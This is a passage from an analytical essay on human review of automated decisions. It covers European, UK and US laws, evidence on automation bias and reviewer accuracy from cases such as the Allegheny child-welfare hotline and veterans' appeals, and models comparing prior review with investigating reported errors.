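| GDPR, Article 22 | A person takes a real part, unless an exception allows full automation | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision was fully automated |
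| UK act of 2025 | No general duty, but tighter limits for sensitive data | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if no person was meaningfully involved |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people oversee high-risk systems | No second decision under these articles |
| Colorado act of 2026 | No duty to review | Human review where commercially reasonable, if the output influenced an adverse decision |
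| Arizona act of 2025 | A doctor reviews each medical denial | No new duty |

### Europe and the token human

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it has to let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

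If a bank employee weighs each loan application before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply, so a refused applicant has no right under it to have someone review the refusal. A bank whose employees review applications only nominally therefore has an incentive to claim that they weigh each one, and the applicant can't see whether they do.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A token human at the lender therefore does not keep such a score outside the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores estimate whether people will repay, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving hers. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost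 always refused consumer loans to people with low scores. To show that it does not draw strongly on the score, a bank would need records of what else its staff considered and of loans they granted despite a low score. However, it could produce such records by approving a few weak applicants every month, without assessing applicants any better.

Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud challenged the company in the Dutch courts. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement amounted to little more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. A company could respond to such a ruling by hiring better investigators, or just by documenting its investigators' qualifications.

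*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers through fully automated decisions and not telling them the decisions were automated. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers, so regulators learned of the practice from the people it had harmed. A fine this large also makes using a token reviewer a financial risk for other companies, if regulators are willing to investigate what the reviewer does.

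Regulators have suggested looking at how often reviewers disagree with the system. According to Green, both the EU's data protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. The Commissioner's 2020 guidance adds that Article 22 still applies to a decision that somebody has "rubber-stamped".

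A high agreement rate is a good reason to look more closely, but it is a poor test of independence, since even the skilled reviewer in the earlier example approved nearly everything. Suppose her employer, worried about the regulator, orders reviewers to override 5 per cent of decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, she would correct about 119 wrong outputs and overturn about 381 correct ones. That would leave about 462 mistakes, more than twice the 200 there would be without review. A colleague who picked 500 files at random would correct only about ten errors, but would meet the same quota and look just as independent on paper.

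The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This is the only definition here that an organisation could not meet through good record-keeping alone. The EDPS also recommends that organisations presume a process is automated if their staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. It offers both the definition and the recommendation as practical advice rather than legal interpretation, so neither is binding.

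The United Kingdom has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits fully automated decisions, with tighter limits on those based on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and give them access to a human who can intervene. A decision counts as fully automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

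A British lender therefore has less reason to employ a token reviewer, because it may automate decisions openly. But it still saves the cost of hearing challenges if it can show that a person was meaningfully involved. Notes on individual cases would be the natural proof, especially if they mention facts the software didn't have. But a reviewer can write such notes after deciding, and software can now draft them for her.

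### What the AI Act expects of people and design

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

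Neither article requires a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. There, in most cases, two competent people have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Working in pairs did not help Skitka's students, but two separate checks may do better. The second person will help most if she does not know what the first concluded.

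Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, which overseers must "remain aware" of. In Skitka's study of students, awareness of the bias reduced only commission errors. A regulator could ask for training records, the system's instructions and a document that gives overseers authority to reverse outputs. An organisation could produce all of these before anyone had reviewed a case, so they show that it prepared for oversight but not whether the oversight works. Testing reviewers with deliberately wrong outputs would give the regulator better evidence, but neither article expressly requires such tests.

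These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, Article 22 remains the main European rule for people refused a loan or a job by software.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions is based on the assumption that a score influences whoever sees it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law. It covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits if a system's output "materially influences" them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a human reviewer does not exempt the organisation.

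Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Under the central provision, as quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a rank, score, classification or recommendation is presumed to have influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. An October draft had applied the presumption only when the decision also matched the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The wording Staney quotes has no such condition.

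An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided analysed substantial information other than the output, that she had the necessary time, expertise and authority, and that the employer has made decisions that departed from the output. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their scores. The presumption applies to her, but her employer can probably rebut it by documenting her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

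Records of time and documents are better evidence than a signature, but an employer can collect them without choosing better candidates. A calendar shows that a manager spent forty minutes on an interview, but not whether she spent them looking for reasons to agree with a score she had already seen. The records are more useful for showing that no real review took place, because a manager who decided on sixty candidates in five minutes cannot have read their work samples.

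Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some participants at an October hearing objected to treating a score as evidence of influence when an independent human review had reached the same result. They have a point, since a good system and a good manager will often agree. But an employer has not broken the law just because its system is treated as having influenced a decision. It has to notify applicants that it uses the system, explain a rejection and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Wrongly presuming influence therefore means some paperwork for the employer, while missing a real case of influence leaves a rejected applicant without these rights.

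California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day and have a much higher threshold. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, urged Colorado to move towards this standard. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a person who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This rules out the most superficial approvals, but it restores the incentive for businesses to document human review to avoid giving people rights.

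Colorado may not test any company's evidence for a while. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and under an order in that case, enforcement cannot begin until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The Department of Law has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). A company whose reviewers approve everything in good faith, with complete records, is unlikely to be an early target.

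### Insurance denials and dismissals

Arizona took the opposite approach for health insurance. Under House Bill 2175, which passed in 2025 and took effect in July 2026, a medical director must review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. The batch signing that former Cigna employees described would break this rule.

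The duty applies only to denials, so an insurer can let software approve claims and reserve its doctors for the decisions that may harm a patient. To help show that a doctor really reviewed a denial, the insurer could record that she opened the file, how long she spent on it, and a reason specific to the patient. But she could still open every file for a minute and confirm every denial. The insurer decides how many denials she must review each day, and it saves money when she agrees with them.

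In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people based on an AI's decision alone. Any such ban raises the question from the Uber case of how much a manager has to do before the decision is hers. The best evidence would be her own inquiry, such as checking the attendance records behind a low productivity score and asking the worker about them. But an employer could settle the outcome first and then hold a ten-minute meeting, and the file would look much the same.

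### Hearing a challenge afterwards

A reviewer who hears challenges has an easier task than one who must sign off on every case, because the person who objects often brings new information and challenged decisions should be wrong more often than decisions overall. Suppose 30 per cent of challenged decisions are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of all decisions. With the same skill and the same aim of making as few mistakes as possible, a reviewer would catch about 72 per cent of the wrong decisions when hearing challenges, compared with 17 per cent when reviewing every case. She would also overturn about 8 per cent of the correct decisions that were challenged.

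Green gives two reasons for doubting the value of a right to human intervention after the fact. People have to ask for it once the harm has begun, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. He also expects the reviewer to override the system badly, as other people do. The second reason is weaker, because most of his evidence comes from people who judged an algorithm's advice without hearing from anyone who knew it was wrong.

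Colorado's act describes this later review more precisely than any earlier one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs to know the system's purpose, its limits and which factors produced the result. Staney reports that the adopted rules require a business to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. Nobody can directly observe whether a reviewer defaults to the output. The share of challenged decisions that the reviewer changes is some evidence, but it also depends on who complains.

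The duty applies only as far as it is commercially reasonable. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, asked the state to let businesses refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job and credit card applications, if they had disclosed the criteria. This exemption would have removed human review where a single systematic fault can affect the most people. The adopted rules require a business to justify refusing a review with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available.

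Even a well-conducted review may leave a fault in the system uncorrected. The rights to a human hearing in the GDPR, the British act and Colorado's law belong to the person who asks for one. If the reviewer finds that the system matched a claimant with someone else's wage record, she has to reconsider that claimant's case, but none of these rights obliges her to find out how many other people the system has mismatched.

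## When prior review does catch errors

The best field evidence for prior review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For more than a year, the hotline's software gave staff some wrong risk scores. The staff apparently did not know about the fault, but they still made the right decision in many of the affected cases.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A call worker at the hotline decides whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. To help with that decision, a program has since August 2016 condensed hundreds of items of administrative data, such as criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare, into a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a child in the family is to be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the investigation becomes "mandatory", and a worker who wants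 to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros where the records held real entries. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with those the model should have produced. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. They sent families with the highest correct scores for investigation at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The visits that followed suggest they chose well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those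 whose displayed score was too low and for 15 per cent of the rest.

Workers did much worse when the score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. Below the top scores, overestimates made no clear difference to workers' decisions.

This asymmetry may arise partly because wrongly low scores are easier to detect. A worker who finds three earlier referrals in the records knows that a very low score cannot be right, but she has no such definite evidence against an inflated score. Reviewers' fears may matter too, since a call worker probably dreads missing a child in danger more than troubling a family for nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations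 that were too high, but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Reviewers in both places corrected errors in one direction better than in the other, so an agency needs to know which errors its own reviewers let through.

The Allegheny study was retrospective, and many of the errors in the scores were mild. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, which is itself a prediction. But the workers were making real decisions about children, which a laboratory study cannot reproduce. The tool also seems to have helped them. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the families it would have rated mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such families, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

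### What the call workers had

The call workers had information besides the score. They had heard the caller and could open the county's data system, where the entries that the software had read as zeros were still correct. They also had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions contributed to the result, but they could not vary them to test this.

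The score also came without an explanation. If workers had seen a list of the inputs, the first one to compare it with the file might have noticed the false zeros. But workers might equally have decided that the list was enough and they didn't need to open the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own state (she is not exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The call workers seem to have met all four. The Cigna doctors, if their former colleagues described them correctly, had the power to stop a denial but had not opened the file they needed to judge when to use it.

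It is unclear how long such conditions last. The study covers the tool's first seventeen months, when the people answering calls had worked without it before. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described is a reason to doubt that they would.

Reviewers who are free to disagree may do so unevenly, following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it does not. This is called "selective adherence". In one experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The same research found no general automation bias. One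 experiment on hypothetical decisions is weak evidence about officials at work, and in Allegheny the tool's introduction had no clear effect on the racial gap in investigations. Still, an agency would miss this problem if it measured only how often reviewers disagree with the software and not whose cases they reopen.

### When a person and software beat either alone

The evidence from Allegheny comes from one office using one tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to prior review.

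Vaccaro and colleagues reported their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
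| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Many pilot projects report success because people usually do better with an AI than without one, as the first row shows, and a vendor can truthfully say so. But an agency deciding whether to have people review its software's decisions needs to know whether the reviewers improve on the software alone. On average, reviewers made the results worse when the software outperformed them and better when they outperformed the software.

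In one study, people and an AI working together spotted fake hotel reviews with 69 per cent accuracy, which was better than people alone (55 per cent) but worse than the AI alone (73 per cent). In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the two together scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the machine's.

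If an agency automated because the software makes better decisions than its staff, staff reviewers will probably overturn some of its correct decisions. If the agency automated to save money, review by capable people should raise accuracy, but it will use up much of the saving.

The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks may not represent how organisations use AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence, which some vendors offer as a remedy, made a significant difference to the combined result.

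### A second look at veterans' appeals

Reviewers with expertise, time and the full file can still achieve nothing. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, an American tribunal, hears veterans' disputes over their benefits, mostly disability compensation. From 1998 it ran a quality review programme in which full-time staff lawyers checked a random sample of the judges' draft decisions for legal errors. If they found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

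The judges were people, so this experiment concerns second looks in general and not automation bias. Its great advantage over the Michigan audit is that the lawyers read a random selection of drafts. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares the 5 to 10 per cent of drafts in the programme with the others, using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed further or how often the court sent a case back for more work (a remand).

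Ho and colleagues attribute the failure to the programme's second purpose, measuring the Board's accuracy. Every error the lawyers found lowered the accuracy figure the Board reported to Congress. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that this figure stayed between 91 and 95 per cent for over a decade and that such performance measures affected the agency's funding. The Board kept the figure high by counting errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the lawyers had passed as free of error, the court still remanded nearly three-quarters of them.

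The lawyers were therefore letting through many of the faults that the court acts on. Three-quarters of all decisions were not necessarily defective, though, because veterans tend to appeal the ones that look weakest. David Ames, who used to run the review office and co-wrote the study, told Stanford News that some of the Board's most talented lawyers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

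A judge who knows that a lawyer may read any of her drafts might write all of them more carefully, and the comparison would miss this effect because it would improve both groups equally. The high remand rate makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, but random selection alone cannot exclude it.

The incentive continued after the period covered by the study's data. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, and that it put its 2018 accuracy at 94 per cent. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the Board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month for types of error it had defined itself, and that it had not fully assessed why the common errors occurred.

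### What an override rate hides

The Board's accuracy figure was in effect an override rate turned upside down, and any organisation that reports how often its reviewers disagree with its software has the same difficulty. The override rate depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, H the reviewers' hit rate and F their false-alarm rate:

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

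Many combinations of p, H and F produce the same override rate. Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 automated decisions and their reviewers override 500. At the first agency, the software is wrong in 200 cases, and the reviewers catch 180 of them but also overturn 320 correct decisions. At the second, the software is wrong in 2,000 cases, and the reviewers catch 400 of them and overturn 100 correct decisions. Both agencies report an override rate of 5 per cent, but 20 of the software's errors remain at the first and 1,600 at the second.

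In Allegheny, workers declined to investigate 34 per cent of the families flagged as mandatory, which shows they felt free to disagree. They overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags and a smaller share of the correct ones, which suggests they also used judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare these rates only because the county had found the fault and recomputed the scores.

An agency that cannot wait for such an accident can plant errors. It takes a file for which it knows the right answer, changes the output to a wrong one and puts the file in a reviewer's queue, with a safeguard to stop the decision from taking effect. The agency can then estimate H from the share of planted errors that reviewers override. It can estimate p from an audit sample, and F by comparing that sample with what reviewers did in the same cases.

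Measuring how many errors reviewers catch by planting some takes more files than a manager might expect. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true hit rate probably lies between 30 and 50 per cent. If one reviewer catches four out of ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, which is too wide a range to justify disciplining her. If one file in fifty contains a planted error, a team has to read 5,000 files to see 100 of them. Planted cases also take up paid time, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. They include only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a good result is little evidence that reviewers would catch a systematic fault that nobody suspects.

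Besides measuring reviewers' performance, planted errors could keep them more alert to real ones. Radiologists and people searching luggage miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. It is not yet known whether this works on benefit files.

### Other remedies and their price

There is more advice than evidence on how to strengthen review. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits by two American advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) concede that research does not yet show which techniques suit benefits work. They still state that human oversight improves outcomes, and cite Green, who mostly argues the opposite.

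The surest protection against anchoring is to hide the software's output until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Suppose the software is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases, an independent caseworker is wrong in 10 per cent, and each decision is a plain yes or no. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 1,160 cases, and the software will be wrong in 180 of these. They will also agree on the wrong answer in 20 cases, which nobody will notice. The agency finds nine-tenths of the software's errors, but it must pay for 10,000 full human decisions and for a third person to settle 1,160 disputes, in most of which the caseworker is wrong. Few agencies will do this for every case. It is more realistic for the most serious decisions, or for a random sample that can also serve as an audit.

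**Sending people only some of the cases.** Faas and colleagues held workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. The workshops did not establish which approach catches more errors.

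A reviewer can catch more errors by reading only the borderline cases, provided the software can identify them. Suppose the 1,000 decisions it is least certain about contain 120 of the 200 errors. With the same skill and aims as in the earlier signal-detection example, a reviewer who reads only these would catch about 60 errors, compared with 34 if she read all 10,000. Errors are common enough in the smaller group to make objecting sensible, and she has ten times as long for each file.

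No one then reviews the other 80 errors, which may be the worst ones. Allegheny's false zeros produced low scores that looked ordinary, so the county could have closed the files of children in danger if it had sent only doubtful cases to a person. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing cases based on the stakes as well as the software's confidence level, and by adding a few at random. There is little direct evidence on dividing the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

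**Rotation and practice.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but have not tested, rotating overseers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate friction to the interface and preserving their skills in the underlying work. A reviewer who rotates every few weeks may never learn that one employer always files its wage reports late. Having each reviewer decide a few ordinary claims a week without the software may be a better use of the same hours. This maintains the knowledge the Allegheny workers relied on, and the results can go straight into the audit sample.

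The Board of Veterans' Appeals defined what counted as an error, employed the people who counted the errors and benefited when the count was low. An insurer's doctor who reviews denials that save her employer money is in a similar position. An organisation could separate reviewers from those who gain by giving the checking to a unit with its own budget, or by letting an outside body define what counts as an error. However, outsiders know less about the work and may need longer for each case. They can also come to depend on the organisation that hires them.

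Reviewers may catch more errors if they expect to answer for how they decided. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable examined decisions more thoroughly and took in more information, which weakened automation bias. It also cites research in which a lighter mental load weakened that bias. An agency that demands justifications without reducing the caseload would be applying only the first finding. Accountability also has to cover approvals, not just overrides.

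### Where prior review is worth its cost

Stopping an error in advance matters most when correcting it later would not undo the harm. If an agency underpays a pensioner by ten dollars and sends the arrears a month later, little harm remains. A child whom the hotline leaves with a violent parent, or a patient who dies while an insurer reconsiders an operation, gets nothing from a successful appeal. Call this remaining harm L. Let K be the harm done by a mistaken override and w the price of the reviewer's time on one case. Then prior review pays for itself when

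p × H × L > (1 − p) × F × K + w

Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour, 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and overriding a correct output does $200 of harm. If she spends half an hour on each case, catches half of the wrong outputs and overturns 1 per cent of the correct ones, review is worthwhile when L, the loss from an uncorrected error, exceeds about $2,200. If she has two minutes and only the software's own summary to read, she may override 2 per cent of outputs, whether they are right or wrong. L then has to exceed about $13,000, although her time costs only a fifteenth as much. These figures are invented, and nobody can put an exact price on a child's safety, but they show that a quick, uninformed check can cost more overall than a slower, better-informed one.

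Spending half an hour on each case is practical only where there are few cases. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 decisions a year takes about three full-time staff, and reviewing a million takes about three hundred. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal advisory body, says that 65 per cent of American asylum officers in a 2008 survey had too little time, by their own account, to decide cases thoroughly, and that the immigration service has since cut back supervisors' review of some draft decisions as caseloads rose. In 2013 the Social Security Administration instead capped its judges at 960 decisions a year, which allows roughly two hours for each. A promise to review every case is credible only with a limit of this kind and a plan for handling any cases above it.

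Time helps only if it lets the reviewer consult something the software did not have, such as the caller's account, the original wage record or the claimant in conversation. If no such source exists, an agency would do better to spend the money on improving the software or handling complaints. If harm is irreversible but there are too many cases to read, the agency can review only the step that causes the harm. For example, a housing office might let software calculate all rent arrears and have a person examine only the evictions.

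Review also makes people wait, which can itself do irreversible harm. Veterans' disputed claims took seven years on average, according to Stanford News, and in one quarter of 2016 an estimated 7 per cent of the cases the benefits administration counted as resolved had ended because the veteran died. An agency can avoid some of this delay by paying approved claims at once and holding only the refusals for human review.

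## How a reported error is investigated, and what the labour buys

An agency that makes a million small decisions a year cannot spend half an hour on each. It could let routine decisions take effect as soon as the software makes them, and have the staff who used to approve them investigate reported errors instead. Staff would still review decisions such as evictions before they take effect, because a later correction may come too late.

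### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal combines arguments that several people made for different purposes. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that people cannot review cases as fast as software decides them. He writes that an organisation with enough staff to examine every decision properly could let them make the decisions without the software. He recommends public debate about how these systems work, but does not suggest what else the reviewers might do.

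Psyche's essay on the right to appeal, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, recommends treating an appeal as a complaint that the system is failing systematically. A student who appeals a computed grade would then be asking for an algorithm that works properly as well as a better grade. The essay warns that appeals about individual results can add errors as well as remove them, and that appeals over grades tend to favour people who are already better off.

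The search for common causes is older than today's software. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that welfare recipients must have a hearing before they lose their benefits. The law professor Jerry Mashaw doubted that hearings alone would make decisions accurate. His *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) examined programmes such as disability benefits, veterans' pensions and public assistance. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) recounts his argument that a hearing suits a claimant who is assertive, knows the programme and can present facts well, and that few welfare claimants fit this description. He wanted agencies, rather than claimants, to be responsible for accuracy, by continually auditing their own decisions and responding to recurring errors with training, money or extra staff.

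The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted this approach in a June 1973 recommendation. ACUS (1973) asked benefit agencies to set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure their decisions against them and use the results to improve. It also asked them to assess evidence-gathering separately from the decision itself, because gathering too little evidence needs a different remedy from deciding badly on sufficient evidence. Mashaw developed the argument in a 1974 article on the "management side" of due process, as he called it, and in *Bureaucratic Justice*, his 1983 book on disability claims.

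Mashaw doubted that claimants could make good use of complaints, so he did not want agencies to wait for them. An agency that relies only on error reports therefore follows only half of his advice, and it also needs to audit a sample of its decisions. The proposal also draws partly on Henry Friendly, a federal judge. In a 1975 lecture, he suggested that a neutral official should gather the facts in some kinds of mass decision-making, where the law usually leaves each side to prove its own case. An investigator who telephones a claimant's former employer is gathering facts in this way.

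Agencies have been slow to adopt these ideas. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American law blog, complains that government processes that seriously affect people often lack even basic error checks. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2022), in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, were still urging agencies to adopt systematic quality assurance almost fifty years after Mashaw's report.

### One wrongly refused claim

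Suppose an agency refuses a woman unemployment benefit for March because its records show that she earned $2,400 that month. She left her job on 28 February. She phones to say that she has not worked since, and that the refusal letter makes no sense.

The clerk who takes the call records it as an error report, although the woman never uses the word "appeal". He attaches the decision number and saves the data used to make the decision, because the next wage update might overwrite that data. He also tells her the deadline for a formal appeal, so that she does not lose her right to one while she waits for an informal answer.

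An investigator then decides how soon the report needs attention, based mainly on what the woman stands to lose by waiting. If her rent is due on Friday, her report comes before one from someone disputing ten dollars. How well she argues should count for little, or the agency will serve articulate people first. The investigator also looks for similar reports, since the same complaint from three people at different firms would suggest a common cause. If the case looks strong, the agency can pay the woman provisionally.

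Next the investigator reconstructs the decision from its record, which contains the inputs, the version of the rules, the output and any staff actions, as they stood on the day of the refusal. The record shows a payment of $2,400 dated 3 March. This supports the refusal, and a reviewer checking the case in advance would probably have approved it. But the investigator has a reason to doubt it, so she calls the employer, who explains that the money was the woman's February salary.

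The employer paid late but reported the payment correctly, including the period it was for, so the investigator does not blame the employer and close the file. Under the law, entitlement depends on when the claimant worked, but the software uses the date she was paid. To test this explanation, the investigator changes only that date in a copy of the case and runs it again, and the refusal disappears. If the explanation is right, the software will also have made the opposite error, giving benefit for March to people who were not entitled to it because they worked that month but received their wages in April. She looks for such people and finds several, none of whom had complained.

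The agency pays the woman her arrears, explains what went wrong and removes from her file the note that she failed to declare earnings. Otherwise, the software might use the note to flag her next claim as suspicious.

The investigator then searches for past refusals in which the claimant earned wages in one month and received them in another, and finds 900. Two colleagues decide a random 50 of these again from scratch and find that 40 were wrong. That suggests about 720 of the 900 were wrong, though the sample is small and the true number could be anywhere from about 600 to 800. The rest were right for unrelated reasons, so if the agency reversed all 900, it would pay about 180 people by mistake. It has to decide each claim again with the correct date. The colleagues also read a sample of refusals that the search did not find, in case the search was too narrow.

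Deciding what to do about the people paid by mistake is harder. The agency can ask for the money back, though they did nothing wrong and have probably spent it, or it can correct the rule for the future and leave past payments alone.

If the team has the authority to order a repair, a programmer changes the date that the software uses. Before releasing the new version, she runs it on old claims, including many that the agency decided correctly, to check that it doesn't change those decisions. A few weeks after the release, staff take a sample of new claims of the same kind and decide them from scratch to see whether the repair worked. A fall in complaints would be weaker evidence, because people may have given up complaining. The investigator also tells the clerk who took the call what came of it, which gives him a reason to record the next report.

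### What 30,000 hours correct

Few agencies have the figures needed to compare how much this work and prior review achieve. The following comparison uses assumed inputs, none of them from a real agency.

A hypothetical agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and 20,000 of them are wrong: 15,000 refusals and 5,000 awards. It has 30,000 staff hours a year for checking, the work of about eighteen full-time employees.

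If the agency spends all these hours on prior review, each decision gets 108 seconds. The reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example who made as few mistakes as possible had a hit rate of 17 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 per cent. At those rates, the agency's reviewers would correct 3,400 errors and create about 1,570 new ones, a net gain of about 1,830. This assumption favours prior review, because few people could judge a benefit claim that well in under two minutes.

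Suppose the agency spends the hours on investigation and 20 per cent of the people it wrongly refused report the error. This produces 3,000 well-founded reports. Suppose another 2,000 people complain about refusals that were correct. If each report takes two hours and staff settle all of them correctly, they use 10,000 hours and correct 3,000 errors. If they use the other 20,000 hours to trace the systematic faults behind a fifth of the 17,000 remaining errors, they correct another 3,400, for a total of 6,400.

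The assumption about tracing faults is the least certain. It would hold, for example, if there were twenty faults, each causing 170 errors and taking 1,000 hours to trace and repair. The payment date fault, which caused about 720 wrong refusals, would justify several times that effort, but a fault that caused five errors would not justify it. If most errors are one-off mistakes, staff will have few faults to trace. The table shows how the result changes when people report less or staff find no faults.

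| Assumptions | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review with a 17% hit rate | 3,400 | 1,570 | 1,830 |
| Investigation, 20% report, a fifth of the rest traced | 6,400 | 0 | 6,400 |
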